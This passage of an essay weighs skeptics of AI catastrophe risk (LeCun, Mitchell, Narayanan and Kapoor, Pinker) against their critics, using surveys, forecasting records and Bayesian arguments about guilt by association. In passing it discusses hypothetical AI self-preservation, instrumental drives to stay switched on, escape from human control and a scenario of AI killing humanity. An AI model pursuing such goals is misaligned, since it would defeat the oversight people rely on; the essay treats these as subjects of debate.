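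Mitchell had applied this to AI risk in a 2019 article for The New York Times. In a common story about AI catastrophe, people give a superintelligent machine a badly worded goal, and it harms humanity by following the words literally. Mitchell found this story incoherent. She argued that a machine that could outwit everyone on Earth would have enough common sense to know what people meant.

A highly intelligent machine probably would understand what people want, but it could do so without caring about it. A good con artist, for example, understands the victim well. To rule out the story, Mitchell needs the stronger claim that a mind can't become highly intelligent without acquiring decent values. That may be true, but the existence of clever, cruel people is evidence against it.

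The linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes a more radical objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the term "artificial intelligence" was a marketing device from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers chess programs, translation software and systems that predict the shapes of proteins. This is a good reason to be suspicious of forecasts about "AI" in general, but it doesn't show whether any one of these technologies is dangerous, just as calling something a "chemical" doesn't show whether it is table salt or nerve gas.

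### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption

Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Kapoor, who was his doctoral student, put less weight on what AI can't do. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but nobody regards as a separate species. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they had to explain that "normal" doesn't mean "mundane or predictable".

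They separate several steps that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations rearrange their work around them. A breakthrough in the first step doesn't speed up the last one by much. American factories began installing electric motors in the late 19th century but didn't get most of the benefit until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned whole buildings to suit the motors.

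Their most recent statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026), gives AI more credit and announces a nonprofit research organization, STABL. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which many forecasters think would cause explosive progress. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

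Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AI will remake the economy in two or three years, but a weaker reason to doubt a catastrophe, because an AI system can harm people who never chose to use it. OpenAI's models could attack Hugging Face whether or not it had adopted them. Kapoor and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that society should build up its defenses. They call resilience the most neglected way of managing AI risks and say it must become central.

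### Similar policies, different reasons

Skeptics and accelerationists often take the same side in policy disputes. LeCun and Andreessen both oppose slowing AI down and defend open-source models. Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that governments can rely on keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them, since they expect capable models to remain widely available.

Their reasons conflict, however. Andreessen writes in the manifesto that we are poised for an "intelligence takeoff", and he wants to hurry because he expects so much from it. LeCun doesn't expect a sudden takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even rapid progress in the laboratory would take a long time to change most people's lives. If AI transformed the economy by 2029, that would support Andreessen's view over theirs.

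In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks AI will almost certainly destroy us, sorts the objections to AI risk into six groups. The technical objections include "Superintelligence is Impossible", and the ethical ones include "Let the Smarter Beings Win", which is close to the post-humanism of Jezos and bayeslord. Someone who believes superintelligence is impossible doesn't need that ethical objection, because they don't expect there to be any smarter beings.

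Narayanan and Kapoor's view undermines Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the objection that clinical trials, not drug discovery, are the bottleneck in medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists propose 200 promising drugs a year and hospitals can test only 50. An AI that proposed 2,000 would save few extra lives until hospitals could run more trials, unless its drugs were much better. Delaying that AI by a year would therefore cause fewer deaths than Andreessen assumes. Kapoor and colleagues want to make drug testing faster, and they criticize people who resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

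They present this as one corner of a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and the other for taking the obstacles seriously. They call taking only the potential seriously technological determinism, and they attribute this position to many AI executives. They add that some of the industry's strongest critics share it, because those critics see slowing the technology as the main way to stay safe. By this standard, the manifesto's picture of an ever-rising techno-capital machine is technological determinism, and so are many of the forecasts of doom that Andreessen mocks.

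Skeptics differ more clearly from accelerationists on regulation. Andreessen lists "risk management" among the names of what he considers an enemy campaign, while Kapoor and colleagues want "a broad portfolio of defenses to manage AI risks". They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. LeCun wants safety standards but opposes slowing development. Timnit Gebru thinks fears of superintelligence distract from the harm companies are doing now, and she wants governments to restrain those companies much more firmly.

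### A survey of AI experts

Famous skeptics may not be typical. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements based on objections that AI researchers had raised in interviews. In these statements, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists.

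| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
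| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |

The first and third figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. It is sensible to hold both views. A civil engineer might think newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still think engineers should worry about it.

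Field found that respondents' answers formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to say that it would have no goals of its own, that people could switch it off and that others overstate the risks. The other group saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control. The first group also wanted AGI sooner than the second.

They also knew less about AI safety. In Field's survey, 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, or supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared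 with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, but the data only slightly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and saying that people overstate the risks was −0.23. Field's conclusion calls this strong, but differences in one account for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The cause could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have a reason to learn the vocabulary, so the correlation doesn't show that skeptics would worry more if they read more.

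Field's own experiment gives the theory little support. Respondents each read one of four short passages, three warning about technology and one an ordinary news story, then rated the statements again. Their opinions barely changed, and Field couldn't show that any passage had made a difference. But only 87 people completed this stage, about 22 per passage, and one excerpt is too little to teach anyone a subject.

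The low response rate could have biased the survey if people who care about AI risk were more likely to answer, and Field admits they may have been. The sample included only about eight to ten safety researchers. Most of them came from the fellowship program that funded the survey, and they knew slightly less about machine learning than the other respondents. Field published the results in February 2025, before several breakthroughs that might have changed the answers about AGI.

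A larger 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, cited in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), found more concern. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Alexander is not a neutral source, but neither survey supports the idea that AI researchers think the subject is silly or that they agree with Yampolskiy.

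### The skeptics' record

Surveys show what experts believe, and outsiders can test those experts by checking their predictions, as Goldman recommends. LeCun's record is mixed. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. By early 2023 OpenAI's models could correctly say what happens to the object. But LeCun had also kept working on neural networks for years when most of his colleagues had given up on them, and today's AI is built on neural networks.

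The philosopher Dan Williams, himself a skeptic, thinks people who expected rapid AI progress have the better forecasting record. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. By contrast, he says, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the next five years of AI has held up surprisingly well.

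One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is bad, since someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen. Still, a forecaster who had said 23% would deserve ten times as much credit for this question, and the superforecasters also underestimated progress on other AI tests in the tournament. They put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Their underestimates of AI progress give readers less reason to trust that number, although forecasters can underestimate AI's mathematical ability without underestimating its danger.

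People who expect a lot from AI have also been wrong. In 2016, long before he began warning of catastrophe, Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI did become good at reading scans, but hospitals still need radiologists, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption would lead us to expect.

Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible skeptic accepts that AI is improving quickly, doesn't deny abilities it already has or will clearly have soon, and doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could reproduce. Bender probably fails this test. She calls the computability of learning and intelligence an unfounded assumption, and one of the dismissals Williams rejects is "stochastic parrots", a phrase from a paper she co-wrote. LeCun's prediction about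 the table also fails the test. Williams names Narayanan as someone who passes.

The people Williams affectionately calls crazy expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, quickly produce superintelligence and transform the world soon afterwards. He doubts this partly because such changes are rare, so anyone who predicts one needs unusually strong evidence. But he thinks the evidence is quite strong. The length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three or four months since 2024. The week he wrote, a mathematician at Anthropic had used the company's AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

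Williams concludes that no skeptical argument he knows is decisive and that the best ones dispute only the speed and scale of the change. This is a useful warning to anyone who treats "not soon" as "never". But a skeptic could accept this conclusion and still not expect a catastrophe, because the three predictions are about how powerful AI will become, not whether people will be able to control it. LeCun's argument about design is mostly about control. His failed prediction about the table is a good reason to doubt his claims about what AI can't learn, but a weaker reason to doubt his claims about safeguards.

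### Alexander and Pinker

Williams counts Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, among the responsible skeptics. Yampolskiy argues that we shouldn't consult psychologists about AI risk at all, just as we wouldn't ask a lawyer about cancer. He also says most AI researchers are the wrong experts, because building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. That leaves mainly AI safety researchers, and few people who thought AI was safe would have chosen that job.

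Pinker expressed his doubts in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. After Pinker posted on social media, Alexander challenged him to a public debate on 20 September 2026 and accused him of calling people like Alexander "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker declined. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), he said formal debates were a spectator sport that rewarded clever put-downs, and set out his arguments in writing instead. Alexander replied on 6 October, and Pinker answered at much greater length in November.

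Alexander's most damaging charge is that Pinker kept predicting that AI would stop improving. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), he says that Pinker began doing so in 2019. Three years later, the two men and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed whether larger models would stop making mistakes like failing to add one trophy to two. Aaronson recalled in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. According to Alexander, Pinker guessed that the mistakes would continue, but GPT-4 added the trophies correctly. In 2023 Pinker said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

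He was wrong on that last point, at least by Williams's measure, since anything that keeps doubling at a steady rate is improving exponentially. Pinker can fairly say that software tasks aren't the whole of intelligence. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The chasm that Kapoor and colleagues describe fits this view quite well. But we can't use the view to predict which problems AI will be bad at, and Pinker's guesses have been poor.

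Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that they will eventually overtake us. He admits that progress will level off at some point, but says nobody has a good argument for where. He adds that the AI models that are best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasts. That suggests a single underlying ability, but cars made in 2020 also beat cars made in 1950 at nearly everything, and nobody concludes that cars have one. Not knowing where progress will level off is a reason not to be confident that it will stop below the human level, but it doesn't justify confidence that it will go far beyond it.

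Alexander also accuses Pinker of personal attacks. He says Pinker has claimed, or shared posts by others claiming, that people fear AI only because they are male, or that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker denied making personal attacks and said he had never called Alexander names. He apologized for any inadvertent offense and praised Alexander's integrity, but stood by calling most doom scenarios "preposterous". He said that attacking an idea "should not be confused with attacking a person", and that his main contribution had been arguments.

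In his manifesto, Andreessen draws the same distinction between ideas and the people who hold them, and Pinker keeps to it better than Andreessen does. Pinker calls the story of a machine that turns our bodies into paperclips "preposterous" and gives reasons for rejecting it. But a post that attributes people's fears to their sex is about the people, and sharing it gives it a wider audience even if the person sharing it has better arguments elsewhere. Readers would have to look at the individual posts to judge how far Alexander's complaint is justified.

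Some of Steven Pinker's criticism concerns how a group reasons, and readers can check it against what the group writes. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people who fear AI catastrophe share a "bad epistemic habit" with parts of the effective altruism and rationalist movements. He said they start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning by adding one dubious assumption after another.

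Skeptics are also right that arguments with many steps often feel far more convincing than they should. If an argument has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the steps before it, the chance that they are all true is 0.8^10, or about 11%. But an 11% chance of human extinction would be terrifying, and the total risk would be higher if there were several different ways for things to go wrong.

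LeCun is much ruder than Pinker. He told Forlini that Dario Amodei was "completely deluded" and that effective altruists in AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia" that led them to make bad decisions. Some employees have sought counseling because they fear their work could do serious harm, but distress that results from the fear doesn't explain why they have it. LeCun's insults neither weaken nor strengthen his argument about sandboxes.

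Alexander was harsh too. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and said he had wanted a debate to watch Pinker squirm rather than to find the truth. He also joked about dueling, but he then quoted Pinker's arguments and answered them in order.

Pinker (2026) opens his November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, by quoting the ending of "AI 2027" in which an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He remarks that its authors had called 2027 the most likely year, and that 2027 was about six weeks away. But they meant the most likely year for AGI to arrive, and the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030. Pinker does mention that their median estimates were later, but a hasty reader could think they had predicted the end of the world for 2027.

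He also objects to Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three chance that AI will wipe out humanity. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026) quotes him as calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". They do suggest more precision than anyone has. But a person who calls a scenario preposterous is also estimating its probability, without saying how low it is. The exact probability matters because even a small reduction in the risk could justify a year's delay.

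Hollis Robbins, writing satirically as Ayn Rand, sees less disagreement between Pinker and Alexander than they do. In her reading, both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. If she is right, Pinker is closer to Alexander on policy than to Andreessen.

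## Whether a movement's conduct counts against people who share its conclusion

Guillaume Verdon and Steven Pinker both dismiss most fears of an AI catastrophe. Verdon spread that view under a pseudonym, in deliberately extreme slogans, while Pinker writes long letters under his own name. A reader who has lost patience with Verdon may feel entitled to take Pinker less seriously too.

The argument for doing so goes like this:

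1. Bad conduct is evidence that someone is unreliable.
2. People who share a conclusion share the sources of their reliability.
3. So a movement's bad conduct should lower our trust in everyone on its side.

People who keep repeating a refuted claim or hide a financial interest give listeners a reason to discount what they say, but people who are merely rude don't.

Step 2 is usually false. People's reliability on a question depends on the evidence they have seen, the training that lets them interpret it, how carefully they check it, and what they stand to gain from the answer. Two people can give the same answer without having any of this in common. If an engineer inspects a bridge and says it is unsafe, her judgment is no less reliable because someone else says the same about every bridge.

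If Verdon's memes made Pinker less credible, as step 2 implies, Pinker's books would also make the memes more credible, which critics of e/acc seldom suggest. Step 2 would also apply to people who fear AI. In 2023 a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to AI safety work, of fraud. If step 2 were true, his conviction would be a reason to doubt Geoffrey Hinton's warnings.

### How much a movement can cost a skeptic

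Some invented numbers show what a reader should do instead. Suppose the reader starts at 50% on the claim that AI risk is low. A careful skeptic has a 60% chance of calling the risk low if it is low, and a 30% chance if it is high. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.3, or 2. After hearing the skeptic call the risk low, the reader should move from even odds to two to one, or about 67% confidence.

A movement, by contrast, would say that the risk is low 90% of the time, whether it is low or high. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9, or 1, so the reader stays at 50%. Finding the movement annoying is no reason to drop below that. Its posts would count against the claim only if its members were more likely to call AI safe when it was dangerous than when it was safe.

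If the skeptic reached this view independently, hearing from the movement as well makes no difference, and the reader should still end up at 67%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the skeptic merely repeats the movement. The probability that the skeptic says the risk is low is then

- 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75 if the risk is low
- 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.6 if the risk is high

The ratio falls to 0.75 ÷ 0.6, or 1.25, and the reader should end up only 56% confident. Other chances of repetition give other results:

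| Chance that the skeptic repeats the movement | Likelihood ratio | Confidence that the risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 67% |
| 10% | 1.75 | 64% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 56% |
| 90% | 1.04 | 51% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

The left-hand column gives the reader's estimate, before the skeptic speaks, of the chance that the skeptic is repeating the movement. That estimate should rise when the skeptic says the risk is low, because people who repeat the movement say so more often. An estimate of 50%, for example, rises to 67%. The results in the table already account for this.

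So the movement's conduct can, at most, give a reader reason to stop counting the skeptic's word as evidence. It matters a great deal whether the skeptic is repeating the movement's claims, and a reader can often find out.

The calculation also applies only when the reader is taking someone's word for a claim. An argument that the reader can check is equally good whether the skeptic invented it or copied it from a meme.

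### Copied claims

Goldman describes two ways that people who agree with someone else can still add evidence. They may have reached the belief independently, as two eyewitnesses do. Or they may have listened to the other person's reasons, thought of objections the other person missed, and found answers to them.

Publication dates often show who reached a conclusion independently of a movement. Pinker published his doubts about AI risk in 2018, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell published theirs in 2019, three years before the first newsletter on e/acc, so they can't have got them from Verdon. If there was any copying, Andreessen probably copied LeCun, since his toaster argument of 2023 is close to what LeCun wrote in 2019. In that case, Andreessen's agreement neither strengthens nor weakens the case for LeCun's view.

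Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor could not have copied their argument from the manifesto, because they argue that adoption will be slow and Andreessen expects the opposite. The dates alone don't rule out copying, since they set out their view in 2025, after the manifesto was published.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared conclusions are. The same wrong answer in two exams gives a teacher more reason to suspect copying than the same right answer does. A skeptic who mistakenly wrote that comparative advantage guarantees high employment at any level of technology might well have got the idea from Andreessen.

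The same tests work for people who fear AI. Critics often say that AI companies invented the danger for profit, which would make everyone who repeats the warning a tool of the companies. Alexander replies that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. LeCun can be defended in the same way based on the dates, so a reader who accepts this defense for one camp should accept it for the other. The defense is limited in both cases, because money that arrives after someone forms a belief can still make the belief hard to give up.

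In *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student applies the idea to MIRI, the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found, and lists things that would change the student's mind. Hearing someone from MIRI agree with Yudkowsky wouldn't change it much. Hearing from an expert who has clearly considered the other side's arguments would change it more, especially if that expert disagrees with close colleagues. The student also gives weight to concessions, and thinks that many skeptics of AI risk, read closely, concede a lot of what the other side says.

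### Common funding, endorsement and silence

Two people who have never met can be unreliable in the same way if the same investor pays both. Goldman adds that a research community may exaggerate its evidence to outsiders because it needs funding, and that a novice will have trouble noticing.

In August 2024 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li published an article opposing a California AI safety bill. Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in her start-up, World Labs, also opposed the bill. Li may well have held the same opinion without the investment, and her worry that the bill would hurt academic and open-source research was reasonable. But a reader counting the bill's opponents shouldn't have treated her and the firm as fully independent. The same applies to ten safety researchers if one foundation pays all of them.

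People who endorse a text take on responsibility for its contents. In November 2023, LeCun, Andreessen and Horowitz signed a letter to President Biden that defended open-source AI against regulation. Readers could fairly hold any false claim in that letter against LeCun, but not one in the manifesto, which he hadn't signed. James Pethokoukis found nothing in the manifesto to disagree with, so he is responsible for endorsing its claims, including the one about comparative advantage.

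Silence is harder to judge, because nobody can correct everyone who agrees with them. LeCun doesn't have to answer every account with "e/acc" in its profile. But people should correct a false claim when others are relying on them to do it. A scientist should object if a movement misuses their research, as Jeremy England did when a novelist misused his. The leader of a group should speak up when followers spread something false in its name. Someone who has shared a false post should say so after finding out. In each case, staying silent counts against the person who did it, not against everyone who shares the conclusion.

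Some skeptics have criticized the accelerationists unprompted. Timnit Gebru mocked the founders of e/acc, and Alan Jacobs attacked Andreessen's reasoning about extinction while sharing his conclusion.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, call people who do this "surprising validators" and encourage people in every camp to say when they agree with the other side or disagree with their own. Readers have good reason to trust someone like Jacobs a little more, because loyalty can't explain what he wrote. But that isn't a reason to trust everyone else less. Most researchers have never published an opinion of e/acc, probably because they were working on other things.

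### If they had good arguments, wouldn't they use them?

The best defense of the transfer argument is that slogans are evidence about the question itself. Andreessen and Horowitz can afford to spend heavily on politics, so they could have paid for someone to develop a good argument. If their side still offers mostly slogans, it may have nothing better.

This inference is sensible when a side has produced only slogans. Suppose a well-funded side has an 80% chance of finding a good argument that AI risk is low if the risk is in fact low, and a 40% chance if the risk is high. The probability of finding no good argument is then 20% if the risk is low and 60% if it is high. The ratio is one-third, so a reader who began with a 50% belief that the risk is low should drop to 25%. Missing arguments can therefore count against a claim, unlike the repetition in the earlier example.

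But the inference depends on there being no good argument anywhere on that side, and it loses its force once other people have supplied one. If a defendant's expensive lawyer spends the trial making jokes, the jury may start to suspect that there is no alibi. If a shopkeeper then turns up with video of the defendant in another town, the jokes no longer matter, and the jury has to look at the video, whether it proves clear or too blurred to use.

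Readers can judge LeCun's argument about design and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption without relying on the movement's conduct. A reader who finds them weak has a reason to worry about AI, but that reason is the weakness of the arguments, not anyone's memes. Even a reader who can't judge them knows that serious researchers have put them forward and that other researchers have had the chance to reply. That makes it much less likely that the skeptics have no good arguments.

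Rich people also have an ordinary reason to pay for slogans, because few voters read position papers. Public First, which supports AI safety regulation, pays for campaigns too, and that isn't evidence that its side lacks serious arguments like those Stuart Russell has published.

The inference still works for particular claims that nobody has defended. The manifesto's murder argument, for example, lacks a premise it needs about the deaths that a delay might prevent. LeCun's confidence in good engineering doesn't provide that premise, because engineers might use the extra time to make systems safer. Readers can count the missing premise against that argument until someone supplies it.

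### Guilt by association

In the 1930s and 1940s, Nazi Germany ran one of the world's most aggressive campaigns against smoking. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared patients with and without lung cancer, mostly in London hospitals, and concluded that smoking was an important cause of the disease. They had collected the evidence themselves, so the Nazis' opposition to tobacco was a very bad reason to reject their conclusion and keep smoking.

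Elizabeth Anderson counts voluntary association with crackpots against a speaker, but her test doesn't depend on step 2, because the association is evidence about the speaker's own judgment. For example, an editor who prints an article denying that HIV causes AIDS has shown poor judgment about articles.

The test also applies to little in this dispute, because it covers only theories that the public already knows to be baseless. The view that people overstate AI risk isn't one of these, since many of the experts in Severin Field's survey agreed with it. Venues also do little to distinguish the two sides, since LeCun, Verdon and Yudkowsky have all been guests on Lex Fridman's podcast.

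Anderson gives a reason not to blame a whole side for its worst members. She tells laypeople to accept a scientific consensus despite "a few instances of error or dishonesty" among the scientists who share it. The comparison is imperfect, because thousands of climate scientists would remain if a few turned out to be frauds, whereas there is no such consensus on AI risk. Still, if misconduct by a few climate scientists doesn't discredit their colleagues, misconduct by e/acc posters can hardly discredit researchers who have never worked with them.

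People also tend to judge a side by its loudest members, who are a poor sample. Suppose a side has 10,000 people, of whom 1% post a hundred times a day, as Verdon said he could, and the rest post once a week. The hundred heavy posters write 10,000 posts a day, and the other 9,900 people write about 1,400. A post picked at random would come from a heavy poster 88% of the time. If the platform also favors extreme opinions, as Verdon says Twitter does, a reader may never see posts from the others. People who fear AI are likewise judged by their most frightened members, who aren't typical of the group.

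Even talking about two sides is misleading. Bristow and colleagues list more than a dozen questions on which people's views of AI vary, such as whether AI companies have too much power and whether open-source models are dangerous. People combine their answers in many ways, and e/acc is only one of many groups. The transfer argument therefore looks much less plausible than it would if everyone belonged to one of two camps. For example, a person can agree with Andreessen about open-source models and with Gebru about corporate power without agreeing with Yudkowsky about anything.

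Bristow and colleagues also point out that well-meaning academics who warn of extinction can unintentionally promote corporate interests. Skeptics can do this too. For example, a lobbyist may quote Mitchell against a safety law she has never read. She might want to choose her words carefully, but being useful to someone with money doesn't make a claim less likely to be true.

### Duncan's reference check

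In September 2026 Ian Duncan, a software engineer, judged the other camp, those who warn about AI, by its community. He was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) traced such warnings to the rationalists, an internet subculture devoted to clear thinking. He described, among other things, workshops that some former participants called coercive and a midwinter ceremony in Berkeley, with a 28-person choir, about the possible end of humanity.

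The most common complaint was that the essay was one long ad hominem, attacking people instead of their arguments. Duncan (2026) replied in *Who Owns the Machines?* that "a reference check is not an ad hominem". He thinks it is fair to look at these people's record when assessing the claim that they should be trusted to keep AI safe, because that claim is about their judgment. He said he was happy to debate the separate claim that AI is very likely to kill everyone on its merits.

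Duncan is right to separate them. A family choosing a babysitter wants to know how the last job went, not to see a proof that the children will be fine. People who ask for a position of trust are asking others to rely on their character, so their conduct is the main evidence of whether to trust them.

But a reference check is about the person applying for the job, and an employer who rejects you because of something your friend's housemate did isn't being careful. Duncan's main example is a training organization that admitted having lent legitimacy to a man who faced credible allegations of abusing two former partners. That is a good reason to ask hard questions of the people who ran the organization, but it isn't evidence about Hinton, who didn't run it.

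Duncan hadn't separated the two claims in September either. He wrote that readers needed to understand the people giving the warning in order to evaluate "the gravity of this warning", which is a question about AI, not about whom to put in charge. A novice can reasonably start by looking at the people giving a warning, as long as the evidence concerns the person who is speaking. By Duncan's account, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning two months before they vested. That makes Coxon's sincerity more credible, and what other people do at rationalist ceremonies doesn't change that.

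When Duncan does discuss extinction, he compares it to a planet-killing asteroid, which would be catastrophic but is improbable. He also says that estimates of AI risk have no base rate behind them and calls them "vibes with a percent sign". These two points don't fit together well. Astronomers know that such asteroids are rare because they can count craters and track asteroids. If nobody has similar evidence for AI, nobody can say that extinction from AI is similarly improbable.

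His best point is that if the people who check AI companies come from the same scene as the people who work at them, they are "independent in name only". He estimates that someone in the Bay Area who changes jobs every few years will work with about 600 people in a decade. If each of them also knows 600, that makes 360,000, or roughly all the engineers in the region. He admits that this exaggerates how many people anyone can reach, because it ignores overlap between people's circles, but he says the overlap makes a small scene even more closely connected. Step 2 holds when evaluators and employees come from the same scene, which is a fair reason to want some evaluators from elsewhere.

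The rule that Duncan applies to the rationalists should apply to the accelerationists too. When Andreessen's firm asks governments to leave AI mostly unregulated, it is asking the public to trust the people who build and fund AI, so the public may check the firm's record. In 2023 the firm wrongly told a committee of the British House of Lords that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can fully explain how AI models reach their conclusions. That false claim is a serious reason to doubt what the firm says about AI safety, but it doesn't count against Mitchell, who wasn't asking anyone to trust the firm.

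### Pinker and Beff Jezos on one list

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Pinker and Verdon both appeared on the public list of people who had signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

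Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized the statement. The signers included safety researchers, AI ethicists, open-source advocates and accelerationists. Among them were Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author; Connor Leahy, who had debated Verdon; and Émile Torres. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

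They could all sign the statement because its wording allows different reasons for signing. It begins with a warning about losing control of AI, but attributes the warning to Anthropic. Soares, who believes the warning, can condemn Anthropic for ignoring it, while Pinker, who finds most such warnings preposterous, can condemn the company for hypocrisy.

The signers also accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", a phrase that is just as flexible because it fits two nearly opposite complaints. According to Constantin, the center says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Verdon has long complained about regulatory capture.

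Max Tegmark, another signer, chairs the Future of Life Institute, which has long called for slower AI development. The title of its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) suggests that the institute objects mainly to the race. Verdon is unlikely to share that objection, since his slogan is "accelerate or die". He more likely signed because he fears that one company will end up controlling the most powerful AI. This is a guess, since the statement doesn't include individual signers' reasons, but it fits what he has said before.

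A reader who took Pinker's signature as a sign that he had joined e/acc would also have to conclude that he had joined MIRI, whose president is Soares. Under step 2, every signer would lose credibility because of every other signer's worst conduct. Torres, for example, would lose credibility because of Verdon, whom Torres has spent years criticizing.

Agreement among people this different is some evidence that a claim is true, though it isn't proof. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from experts who have different perspectives, and argues that both kinds of independence make a group less likely to go wrong. The signers certainly have different perspectives.

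It is less clear how independently they decided. They signed a text that an organizer had circulated, and a list of signers doesn't show how many people refused. Verdon and several others also run their own technology companies. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the center as joining "a rare coalition", but the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the center. This is a small lapse in openness, and a reader who criticized Verdon for not mentioning his company should notice it too.

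Readers can check the accusations without settling any of this. For example, the center says that in February Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Anyone can check that claim by comparing the old and new versions of the company's policy, regardless of who signed.
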